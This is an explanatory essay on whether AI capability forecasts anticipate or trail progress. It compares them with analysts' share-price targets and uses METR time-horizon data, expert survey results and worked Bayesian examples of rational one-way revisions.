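# Whether forecasts of AI capability anticipate progress or follow it

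## What it means for a forecast to trail events

AI capability forecasts estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Academic researchers, forecasting websites, think tanks and AI companies publish them, and governments and investors use them to decide how soon to prepare for future systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that over about five years, expert estimates of when human-level AI would arrive had moved from around mid-century toward the near term. It also found that traders on prediction markets often moved their estimates earlier soon after a company released a major model.

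When forecasts change after new AI systems are released, forecasters may have learned something new and adjusted as they should. Or they may have repeatedly expected too little and changed their forecasts only once everyone could see what the new systems could do.

Sceptics have had the same suspicion about stock analysts for decades. They complain that analysts raise their target prices after a share has risen and cut them after it has fallen. A target price is usually the price at which the analyst expects the share to trade in twelve months. Finance researchers have tested this complaint on large samples, so their work is a good guide to what "trailing" could mean and how to detect it.

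### What forecasters put a number on

AI forecasts come in five main kinds, and they do not all put a number on the same thing.

In an expert survey, AI researchers give the year by which they see a 50% chance of some milestone, or the chance they see by a fixed year, and the organisers report a median. The milestone is usually high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On a forecasting website such as Metaculus, anyone may enter a probability or a date, change it at any time and earn points for accuracy, and the site combines the entries into one crowd forecast. On a prediction market such as Manifold, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a contract that pays 100 and trades at 30 implies a probability of roughly 30%. Crowds and markets both need questions that somebody can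 settle, and Sarma and colleagues point out that question writers must therefore choose a narrower target than "human-level AI" in the broad sense. A narrower target is easier to reach, which probably makes these dates earlier than the survey dates.

Trend extrapolation uses past measurements to forecast a quantity at a given date. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A system that METR tested in December 2025 had a horizon of nearly five hours. At the same pace, the horizon would grow by a factor of almost 11 in two years, to about 50 hours by the end of 2027. Other modellers project computing power instead, and estimate when developers will be able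 to afford a reference amount, such as an estimate of the computation the human brain performs.

The fifth kind, the scenario, is a story with dates attached. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes one path from the systems of that time to AI that automates AI research. A scenario is hard to score because a detailed path is always less probable than any single step in it, and because readers can count a near miss as a success or a failure.

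Many forecasts of the first four kinds concern a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmarks are convenient because the scores are public and hard to dispute, but they become saturated when scores approach the maximum and stop measuring progress. On Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a broad exam of academic knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 44% of questions correctly in 2020. By 2024 several leading models exceeded 86%, compared with about 90% for human experts, and the benchmark was nearly saturated. Someone who predicts 90% on a saturated test can hardly be wrong by much, even if they have badly misjudged the field.

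### Whether price targets lead or follow

Suppose an analyst always sets the target for a share at its current price plus 15%. When the share trades at 100, the target is 115. If the share climbs to 140, the analyst raises the target to 161, and if it drops to 90, the analyst cuts the target to 103.50. Clients see a professional responding to events, but they could calculate each target themselves from the current price. The target adds no information about next year, even if it happens to come true.

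Real analysts' price targets do more than repeat the current share price. *An Empirical Analysis of Analysts' Target Prices* (Brav and Lehavy, 2003) examined targets issued between 1997 and 1999 and found that share prices moved significantly when analysts revised their targets, even after allowing for simultaneous changes to their earnings forecasts and buy or sell recommendations. Investors would have had no reason to react if the targets had merely repeated the price.

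The targets were poor predictions, though. Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013), in *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?*, examined twelve-month targets from 2000 through 2009. The targets' implied returns exceeded actual returns by an average of 15%, and the average miss, ignoring direction, was 45%. Only 38% of targets were met at the end of the twelve months, while 64% were met at some point during them. Some analysts were persistently better than others, but the difference was too small to matter much in practice, and investors reacted no more strongly to analysts with a good recent record.

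The most direct evidence on whether forecasts lead or follow events comes from analysts' target prices for UK shares. Ho, Strong and Walker (2018), in *Modelling analysts’ target price revisions following good and bad news?*, collected 27,288 revisions to these targets, covering 1,104 shares between 2003 and 2014. For each revision, they measured the share's return relative to the market since the same analyst's previous target. This measure alone explained about 42% of the variation in revisions. Adding the market's return, other analysts' revisions and some fixed differences between brokers, industries and years raised the figure to 52%.

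Analysts do follow the price, but much more loosely than the invented analyst does. Under a strict "price plus 15%" rule, each percentage point of return would move the target by 1.15 points, and returns would explain practically all of the revisions. In the fuller model of Ho and colleagues, each point of return relative to the market was associated with 0.73 points of revision. Analysts also adjusted their targets too little. Shares that had lagged the market had done so by 13.1% on average, while analysts cut their targets by an average of 10.5% of the earlier share price. The targets on those shares ended up 15% above the current price, compared with 9% for shares that had beaten the market. Ho and colleagues caution that news about a company can move its price and its analysts' targets at the same time, with neither following the other.

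Slowness shows up more clearly in the consensus, the average target that financial websites display. In *Consensus Analyst Target Prices*, Palley, Steffen and Zhang (2019) studied 465,797 monthly observations of companies from 1999 to 2018. The consensus implied an average return of 21.7%, but the shares returned 9.3%, and those with the highest implied returns went on to do worst. The researchers attribute this partly to old targets. When bad news lowers a share's price, some analysts cut their targets and others don't, so the average stays high and the share looks like a bargain. Leaving out old targets weakened the effect but did not remove it, so real uncertainty about these companies also played a part. In the published version, *The Effect of Dispersion on the Informativeness of Consensus Analyst Target Prices* (2025), they attribute the outdated targets to analysts' incentives. Even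 without those incentives, a crowd forecast can be distorted in the same way when members enter a number and don't return to update it.

Analysts usually leave their price targets unchanged. In the 41,640 reports studied in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), they kept the previous target in 62.6% of cases, raised it in 22.6% and lowered it in 14.8%. When they revised it, the median change was 7.5%. These targets do not track the price day by day, so a forecast can fall behind because it is left unchanged as well as because it is revised to follow events.

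### A definition

The complaint about price targets combines two separate problems. The first is bias, meaning that the forecasts come out too high, or too low, more often than chance would explain. The second is chasing, meaning that the forecaster revises mainly because of the latest published result.

A forecast that consistently errs in one direction but is never revised in response to events is biased, but it does not trail them. An example is the forecast of someone who said in 2015 that machines would never write a good program and has not changed their view since.

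In the familiar case, a forecast trails events even though it always predicts some progress. Suppose the best score on a benchmark goes 30, 50, 70, 90 in successive years, and a forecaster always expects next year's score to be five points above today's. The forecasts are 35, 55 and 75, and each is 15 points too low. The forecaster raises the forecast by 20 points every year, but each increase only reflects the 20 points the score has already gained.

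Trailing is easier to overlook when the forecasts are not consistently too high or too low. Suppose scores alternate between rising 18 points one year and 2 the next, and the forecaster always expects the last gain to repeat. The forecast is 16 points too high after a big year and 16 points too low after a small one, so the errors average out to zero. But anyone who had watched for a few years could have predicted every error.

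A trailing forecast changes mainly in response to results already published, and does so in a way that makes its errors predictable. The definition needs the second condition because every sensible forecaster responds to published results. Forecasters can under-react by revising too little on new evidence, as in the first example, or over-react by revising too much, as in the second, and both leave a predictable error. An anticipating forecast, by contrast, gave the later result substantial probability before the evidence was public. A probability of 30% can be enough if given in advance, whereas a forecast made the morning after doesn't anticipate the result even at 95%.

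### The martingale property

Probability theory has an exact way to say that a forecast leaves no foreseeable revision behind. Let Fₜ be a person's forecast today of some fixed quantity, Fₜ₊₁ the forecast that he or she will hold tomorrow, and Iₜ everything known today. The forecast has the martingale property if

E[Fₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = Fₜ

If the expected value of tomorrow's forecast, given what is known today, differs from today's forecast, the forecaster already has a reason to change it and has not done so.

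Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that some AI system will pass a certain exam by the end of the year. A laboratory is about to publish a test result, and the forecaster thinks a strong result and a weak one are equally likely. The forecaster would move to 60% after a strong result and 20% after a weak one. The average of 60 and 20 is 40, so the forecast is consistent, even though it will move 20 points either way. If the forecaster would instead move to 70% or 30%, today's forecast should be the average of those, 50%.

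The property therefore allows large revisions and even several in the same direction, since these can happen by chance. It rules out revisions that the forecaster could have expected on average, and economists test for those by checking whether past revisions predict later ones. The property applies to probabilities and averages, but not necessarily to median dates, which most surveys of AI researchers report.

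### Calibration and the Brier score

Consistency alone does not make a forecaster accurate, and for that the usual yardsticks are calibration and the Brier score. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which he or she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, events at 20% about 20% of the time, and so on. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

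Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability in forecast i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

Neither measure detects lateness unless the scorer accounts for when each forecast was made. For example, a crowd might forecast 10% for the first nine months of a ten-month question, then 95% for the last month, after a company releases a model that all but settles the matter. If the answer is yes, the crowd's final forecast has a Brier score of 0.0025, which is excellent. Its average score over the ten months is 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always forecasting 50%. A good track record on questions that closed shortly after the decisive news shows that a crowd responds to news. Only its early forecasts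 can show whether it anticipated that news.

### Where the comparison with share prices breaks down

A share price already reflects investors' expectations. If they think a company will have a successful product next year, they bid the share up now. Today's price plus a normal return is therefore close to the best forecast most people can make, and an analyst who follows the price at least uses the judgment of everyone who trades.

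A benchmark score, unlike a share price, does not reflect expectations about the future. It is the share of tasks that today's best system got right. A score of 62% would be the same whether the next model were a month away or cancelled, and it would not change if developers doubled their spending on computing. Forecasters who set next year's score by adding a little to this year's therefore ignore information that a market would have included in a price. Some of that information is public. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Following the latest number is a more serious fault in an AI forecaster than in a stock analyst. Prediction-market contracts are the exception because their prices do reflect expectations. A contract's price corresponds to a share price, and a jump after a release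 may be no more blameworthy than a jump in a share price after surprising earnings.

Share prices also fall about as readily as they rise, whereas the best score so far on a fixed test can only rise or stay the same. A forecaster who is too cautious will therefore repeatedly guess too low, and will seem to trail events to anyone who checks only the direction of the errors.

The last difference between analysts' price targets and AI forecasts is timing. A twelve-month target refers to a new date each time an analyst issues one, so successive targets forecast different quantities, and the martingale property does not apply to them directly. Forecasts of the year in which HLMI will arrive keep the same subject from one survey to the next, which makes their revisions easier to interpret. But price targets come due within a year, and researchers can check hundreds of thousands of them, while no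 forecast of HLMI's arrival has yet come true, and only those that named a year now past have failed. So far, the only AI forecasts that can be checked in any number are short-dated, and most of those are about benchmarks.

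## The case that AI forecasts trail progress

People who think AI forecasts trail progress mostly accept that forecasters look at the evidence, but complain that forecasters wait for evidence they could have seen coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, once described the life of a slightly better reasoner as "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", where updating means changing a probability in response to evidence. In his view, a good reasoner makes the whole change early, and their estimates then move up and down unpredictably.

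In May 2022 Yudkowsky criticised Metaculus forecasters for moving their dates so far after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could both handle text and play games. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, agreed with him in the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a post critical of Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo argued that Gato only combined components that researchers had already published, so the forecasts should have moved before the announcement. David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, disagreed. Johnston had doubted that anyone would bother to build one system for that particular mix of tasks, and Gato removed that doubt, moving Johnston's date from 2034 to 2026.

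An eight-year jump can therefore be a sensible response to an event that resolved a real doubt, or a late response to old news. Which one it is depends on what the forecaster believed about the event beforehand, not on the size of the jump.

### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked the complaint out more carefully in a 2023 essay. Its subject is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, rather than the date of any capability. Carlsmith had noticed that people often became much more worried after trying a new system such as GPT-4, and argued that many of them should have been more worried already. The argument runs as follows:

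1. Rational probabilities have the martingale property, so today's equals the average of those expected later.
2. People can already predict, with fair confidence, that AI systems will get much better.
3. They can also predict that meeting a much better system will make them more worried.
4. They have no reason to dismiss that later worry as a mistake.
5. So they should be more worried now.

In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But Carlsmith suggests that people underestimate in advance how strongly they will react. If they guess that a scary-smart model would move them only to 20%, their probability today will be 18%. When the model turns out to be scary smart, as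 they expected, they jump to 50%.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. People who fear flying know they will think a crash more likely once they board, but that is no reason to raise their estimate now. Someone who thinks new AI models dazzle people for a few weeks could make the same argument about their future reaction to GPT-6. Carlsmith calls this a judgment call and usually trusts the later self, who has seen more.

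The first premise also implies that a rational person can never think their probability is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold. Carlsmith published an estimate of 5% in 2021 and more than doubled it soon afterwards. Within those limits, a rational person can still think a move in one direction is more likely, as long as the less likely moves in the other direction would be larger.

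The same arithmetic applies to capability forecasts, but Carlsmith himself had expected the models to improve quickly, and only his emotional reaction was late. Finding out whether capability forecasts are also late requires checking the forecasting record.

### Todd's eighteen months of forecasts

The broadest recent check of that record is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd writes about AI and forecasts it. Superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

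Todd's own forecasts were mostly too slow as well. Some came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer regular rounds of questions. In three cases the result fell within the range he had given. His other two forecasts were far too low, including one for FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems.

The forecasts on record were mostly too low, but they cover a single period in which AI improved faster than most people expected. If forecasters all underestimate the same trend, their errors on mathematics, coding and revenue are not independent. A run of low forecasts could therefore come from a lasting tendency to underestimate progress or from bad luck in this one period. The causes that Todd and others name help to distinguish these explanations, because some would recur in any period of progress and others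 would not.

### An out-of-date starting score

A forecast usually starts from the best published result, which may be months behind the best existing system. LEAP's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, is an example. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the organisers' account of the round, reports that panellists forecast the longest METR time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of 2026.

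The organisers gave a starting figure of 1.5 hours. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. With steady exponential growth, the horizon after d days is

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(d / T)

where T is the doubling time in days. From 20 April to the end of the year is 255 days. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in that time implies a doubling time of about 216 days, or roughly seven months. If the horizon doubled every four months instead, it would reach about 6.4 hours.

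On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast for December was only 18 minutes longer, though more than seven months remained.

Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, so a model with about twice the stated horizon may already have existed when the survey opened. METR's measurement page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, that METR can publish results well after it starts a measurement, and that it skips some models. When METR added Mythos Preview, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

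Starting from an old score makes a forecast trail progress, because the best published result can match the best existing system or fall short of it but, apart from random noise, can't exceed it. A forecaster can correct for the delay by extrapolating the starting score to the present. If the newest result is two months old and the horizon doubles every four months, a starting score of 1.5 hours becomes about 2.1 hours. That correction would still have left the panel well short of 3.1 hours, so part of the Mythos result was probably a real surprise.

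### Halfway between a slow trend and a fast one

Todd blames many of his early misses on uncertainty about which of two trends would hold. By early 2025, progress had been faster for about a year, and nobody knew whether it would stay fast or fall back to the older pace. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons in January with a larger set of tasks. It found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR finds very similar trends for the 80% horizon, so the same rates can be applied to LEAP's question. The table projects the horizon to the end of 2026 at each rate, starting on 20 April from either the panel's figure or the Mythos Preview result.

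| Doubling time | From 1.5 hours | From 3.1 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 3.7 hours | 7.6 hours |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 5.8 hours | 12 hours |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 10.9 hours | 23 hours |

The median expert's 3.4 hours is below every figure in the table. It is slightly less than the slow trend gives from a starting score that was about to double. The experts' longer-range forecasts were slower still. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. On the 196-day trend, even from 1.5 hours, that would happen in August 2027. Todd, by contrast, forecast about six hours for the end of 2026, close to what a four-month doubling gives.

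*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made on 14 January 2026. The best 50% time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40, because recent progress might have been faster than the trend. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. By March Cotra expected the horizon to exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

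Cotra's allowance for faster progress was small. A time horizon of five hours in mid-January would grow to about 32 hours by December if it doubled every 131 days, and to about 77 if it doubled every 89 days. METR published those two doubling times two weeks after Cotra's forecast, so Cotra could not have used them. Cotra's later revision was very large for a response to one noisy measurement, whose 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Cotra also had other evidence. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and AI agents had recently written a working browser and a compiler.

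A forecaster who gives two trends equal weight should aim somewhere between them and will miss whichever one occurs, which is ordinary error. A bold forecast can also miss. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments for a very fast 2025, perhaps with a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but by much less than an eight-hour horizon would have required.

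The hedge becomes a trailing forecast if the forecaster doesn't shift weight toward the fast trend as new models land on it. By April 2026 METR had published the faster rates and added Opus 4.6, so a forecast on the old trend was harder to defend than a year earlier. Todd reports correcting the mistake by the end of 2025 and says the forecasts made after that were more accurate.

### Whether progress really sped up

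The case against the experts depends on the faster trend being real. Todd also cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, which found faster progress after 2024 across AI capabilities more generally. But much of the detailed evidence comes from METR. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited a selected public record up to August 2026 and traced 52 of its 71 quantitative results to METR's programme. Those 52 results are not independent confirmations, because they share one set of tasks and one scoring process.

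Changing the tasks also changed the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's older set and 131 with the new one. The January update raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut that of one GPT-4 version from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured both ways and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new. A forecaster who had predicted the old measure perfectly would therefore look too slow on the new one, through no error of judgment.

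The trend holds up when other people rework the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, because a consistent error as large as the differences between individual human testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

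Another problem is that doublings of the time horizon are not all equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer, and found that difficulty barely rises between about two and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes on the new tasks, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 may reflect how little difficulty rises in this range.

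But growth stayed fast after models had left the easy stretch. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 2.4 times in nine months, or about once every 113 days. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the speed-up doesn't seem to be only a product of the scale.

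### Where the time horizon stands now

METR can no longer measure the best models well with these tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices, and that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By 20 November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

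Estimates of the current 80% horizon therefore differ widely. In October, Todd thought it was on track to reach about six hours by the end of the year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that it was 26.7 hours on 1 September, based on a conversion from models' scores on a broader index of capabilities. The experts' median of 3.4 hours was too low by a factor of nearly two if Todd is right, and by a factor of nearly eight, with four months of the year left, if Naam is right.

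Naam does not believe that AI can do 27-hour jobs. He contrasts that figure with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies, about 12 minutes and nine minutes at the same success rate. Unlike much office work, benchmark tasks have clear goals that a computer can score. A forecaster who expected slow progress on ordinary work may have been closer to the truth than LEAP's question suggests. But the panel was forecasting METR's measure, and on that measure its forecast was too low by any of these estimates.

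### A logarithmic trend read as a straight line

Todd also admitted to misjudging trends on benchmarks where scores grow by a steady proportion. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%, when it is equal to a rise from 10% to 20%.

Suppose the best score doubles every year, from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and 32, and a forecaster always adds last year's gain to the latest score. The forecasts for the last three scores are 6, 12 and 24, which are too low by 2, 4 and 8 points. The forecasts trail progress even though the forecaster raises them every year. Anyone who plotted the scores on a logarithmic scale could have predicted each miss.

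This error is also one of the easiest to correct, but only up to a point. A score that has doubled from 32% to 64% can't double again, because no system can score 128%. As scores rise, it works better to double the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Doubling the odds takes a system from 2% to about 4%, but from 80% only to about 89%. A forecaster who learns to expect doublings from the early scores and keeps expecting them will start to overestimate scores as the benchmark approaches saturation.

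### Stronger models that forecasters have not seen

AI companies test models for weeks or months before releasing them, so their staff know about progress that outside forecasters can't yet see. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It reached that view on 23 September 2026 and published a summary of its evaluation 47 days later.

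Sometimes the public never sees the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen that evidence, remained very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

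Forecasters who treat the best public model as the best in existence will trail progress, because they will have to raise their forecasts at almost every release. They know that companies hold unreleased models, and they can estimate the usual gap between these and public models from past releases. If they allow for that gap, they will sometimes overestimate it. They will also forecast too low when a company has hidden an unusual advance, but they cannot be blamed for that.

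Forecasters may often need less inside knowledge than this suggests. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still judged the model roughly on trend, and a little further information from Anthropic supported that view. A forecaster who had extended the recent public trend would have expected about that much progress.

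## The case that one-way revisions can be rational

Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that good forecasting often involves repeated revisions in one direction, such as raising an AI forecast after every strong release, even though this looks like a failure to learn. Yudkowsky and others who object to steady drift expect a rational forecast to move up and down at random. Lewis replies that the martingale property requires only that the possible later forecasts average out to the current one, so a rise need not be as likely as a fall. A forecaster can expect a small rise nine times in ten, as long as the tenth case is a fall nine times as large.

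### Many small steps and one large one

A reader's comment under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives a clean example. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and people trade on whether it will show a 0 at least once. With n rolls left, the right price is

P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The price starts at 65%. If no 0 comes up, it falls each day, to 61%, 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and finally 0%. Someone who saw only the chart might think the traders had been too slow to lower the price.

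But on the first day the price had a 90% chance of falling by 3.9 points and a 10% chance of rising by 34.9 points, to 100%. These average out to no change, so nobody could expect to profit by selling at 65%. The chart slopes steadily down only because the die never showed a 0, which happens about 35% of the time.

Share prices can drift in the same way during a takeover. In an example from the same discussion, a company offers $200 for each share of a firm that trades at $100. The price jumps to about $170, then climbs towards $200 as the closing date approaches. If the share would fall back to $100 after a failed deal, $170 implies a 70% chance of success, and each week without bad news raises that chance a little.

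The forecast for a question with a deadline, such as whether AI will pass some test by 2030, should therefore fall slightly in each month without news. That cannot explain AI forecasts that have risen. A forecast drifts upwards if the awaited event would prevent the outcome being forecast. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives the example of someone who thinks AI will cause a catastrophe unless a researcher first works out how to make it safe. Each year without a solution slightly raises that person's probability of catastrophe, and a convincing solution would cut it sharply.

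Lewis's main example has no such effect of passing time. In January 2022 Metaculus forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Lewis supposes that the next favourable piece of news would raise the forecast to 63% and the next unfavourable one would lower it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, favourable news must have a two-thirds chance:

⅔ × 63% + ⅓ × 54% = 60%

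A forecaster who thinks Macron will probably win expects the news to favour him, but can't be certain it will. Good news therefore still justifies raising the forecast slightly, and bad news, which is more surprising, justifies lowering it by more. If the good news keeps coming, the forecast rises in small steps until election day.

A forecaster's next revision depends on how the evidence will arrive as well as on which outcome is more likely. Lewis's short version, that the current probability determines which way later revisions will lean, is true only if other things are equal. The die market starts at 65% in favour of a 0, yet its next move is down nine times in ten, because the evidence for a 0 can arrive only all at once.

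Revisions to forecast dates can also tend in one direction, because these forecasts often have a long tail. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a milestone will arrive around 2035 and a 20% chance that it will take until around 2085. The mean date is 2045. Better evidence will probably move the mean ten years earlier, with a smaller chance of moving it forty years later. This defends forecasters who report means, but it is a weaker defense of revisions to the medians in surveys of AI researchers. The median in this example is already 2035, and the more likely evidence would leave it there.

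### Two trends and a run of strong releases

Todd's early misses came from not knowing whether AI would follow a slow trend or a fast one. An invented example with the same uncertainty shows how closely rational learning can resemble trailing progress. A forecaster predicts the longest time horizon at the end of next year. It will be 20 hours on the slow trend and 60 hours on the fast one. The forecaster gives each trend a 50% chance, so the forecast is the average, 40 hours.

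Each new release is either strong or weak. A release has an 80% chance of being strong on the fast trend and a 40% chance on the slow one, so a strong release is twice as likely on the fast trend. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster should double the odds on the fast trend after each strong release. Three strong releases in a row move the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and then 8:1, which raises the probability of the fast trend from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 89%.

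A weak release has a 20% chance on the fast trend and a 60% chance on the slow one, so seeing one divides the odds of the fast trend by three. The table shows what the forecaster should predict after each strong release and how the next release could change that prediction.

| Strong releases so far | Belief in fast trend | Forecast | Chance the next is strong | Forecast after a strong one | Forecast after a weak one |
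|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40 hours | 60% | 46.7 hours | 30 hours |
| 1 | 67% | 46.7 hours | 67% | 52 hours | 36 hours |
| 2 | 80% | 52 hours | 72% | 55.6 hours | 42.9 hours |
| 3 | 89% | 55.6 hours | 76% | 57.6 hours | 49.1 hours |

If the fast trend is the true one, the chance of three strong releases in a row is 51%. Someone looking back on that history would see four forecasts, all below the eventual 60 hours, and a rise after every release. But none of these steps was a mistake, because in every row the two possible next forecasts, weighted by their chances, average out to the current one. The forecaster therefore never had a reason to raise the forecast early.

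On the slow trend, the same forecaster would usually have ended up lowering the forecast. The most common result is one strong release and two weak ones. If they come in the order weak, strong, weak, belief in the fast trend goes from 50% to 25%, then 40%, then 18%, and the forecast ends at 27 hours. All four forecasts in that sequence are too high.

The defence depends on two of the forecaster's judgments, the 50% at the start and the doubling of the odds. A sluggish forecaster might treat a strong release as only 1.2 times as likely on the fast trend. Their probability would then go from 50% to 55%, 59% and 63%, rising after every release but by much too little. Because the revisions go in the same direction in both cases, critics who want to show that AI forecasters are slow have to show that the revisions were too small for the evidence.

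### Why one history of AI is weak evidence

Critics can point out that forecasts have been too low on many benchmarks. If ten forecasts were independent and each had a 50% chance of being too low, all ten would be too low only once in 1,024 cases, so seeing ten low forecasts would be strong evidence of bias.

But scores on mathematics, coding and long software tasks have a common cause. Developers train the same few models with more computing power and better methods, and the scores rise together. If the ten results all depend on whether AI follows the fast trend, the chance that all ten forecasts are too low is close to 50%. For n forecasts whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent ones as

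n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, the answer is 1.2. Even at 0.5 it is only 1.8.

Economic forecasters have had the same trouble. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) examines 22 series of professional forecasts for the US economy, mostly running from the 1980s or earlier to 2016. In all nine interest rate series, the average forecast was 0.41 to 0.54 percentage points too high, while the average error in most of the other series was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers think this is probably because interest rates fell over the whole period and forecasters adjusted only partly to the decline. If so, the nine errors have the same cause and should not be counted as nine separate failures.

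Forecasters can make the same counting mistake themselves. A comment on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes someone who hears several people announce a new belief, one after another, and becomes a little more convinced each time. If all those people relied on the same evidence, the listener will end up too confident. An AI forecaster who raises a forecast separately for each of five records set by a single model may also be overcounting. In that case the forecast rises steadily because the forecaster is over-reacting, and jumping ahead to where the trend seems to lead would make the error worse.

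A history that also included slow periods would be much more informative. Until one exists, disappointing releases are the most useful evidence. In the invented example, a weak release after two strong ones should cut belief in the fast trend from 80% to 57%, while another strong one should raise it by only nine points. Forecasters who raise their estimates after every good release but hardly react to a poor one do not fit the rational account.

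### Why a drift still counts against a forecaster

Lewis grants that sluggishness can also produce a slow one-way drift. Sluggish forecasters probably drift this way more often than good ones, because they are still reacting to old news when new news arrives. In the two-trend example, a prompt forecaster who sees two strong releases and then a weak one moves from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 57%. A forecaster who always reacts one release late stays at 50% after the first release, then moves to 67% and 80%, so the late forecast is still rising after the weak release.

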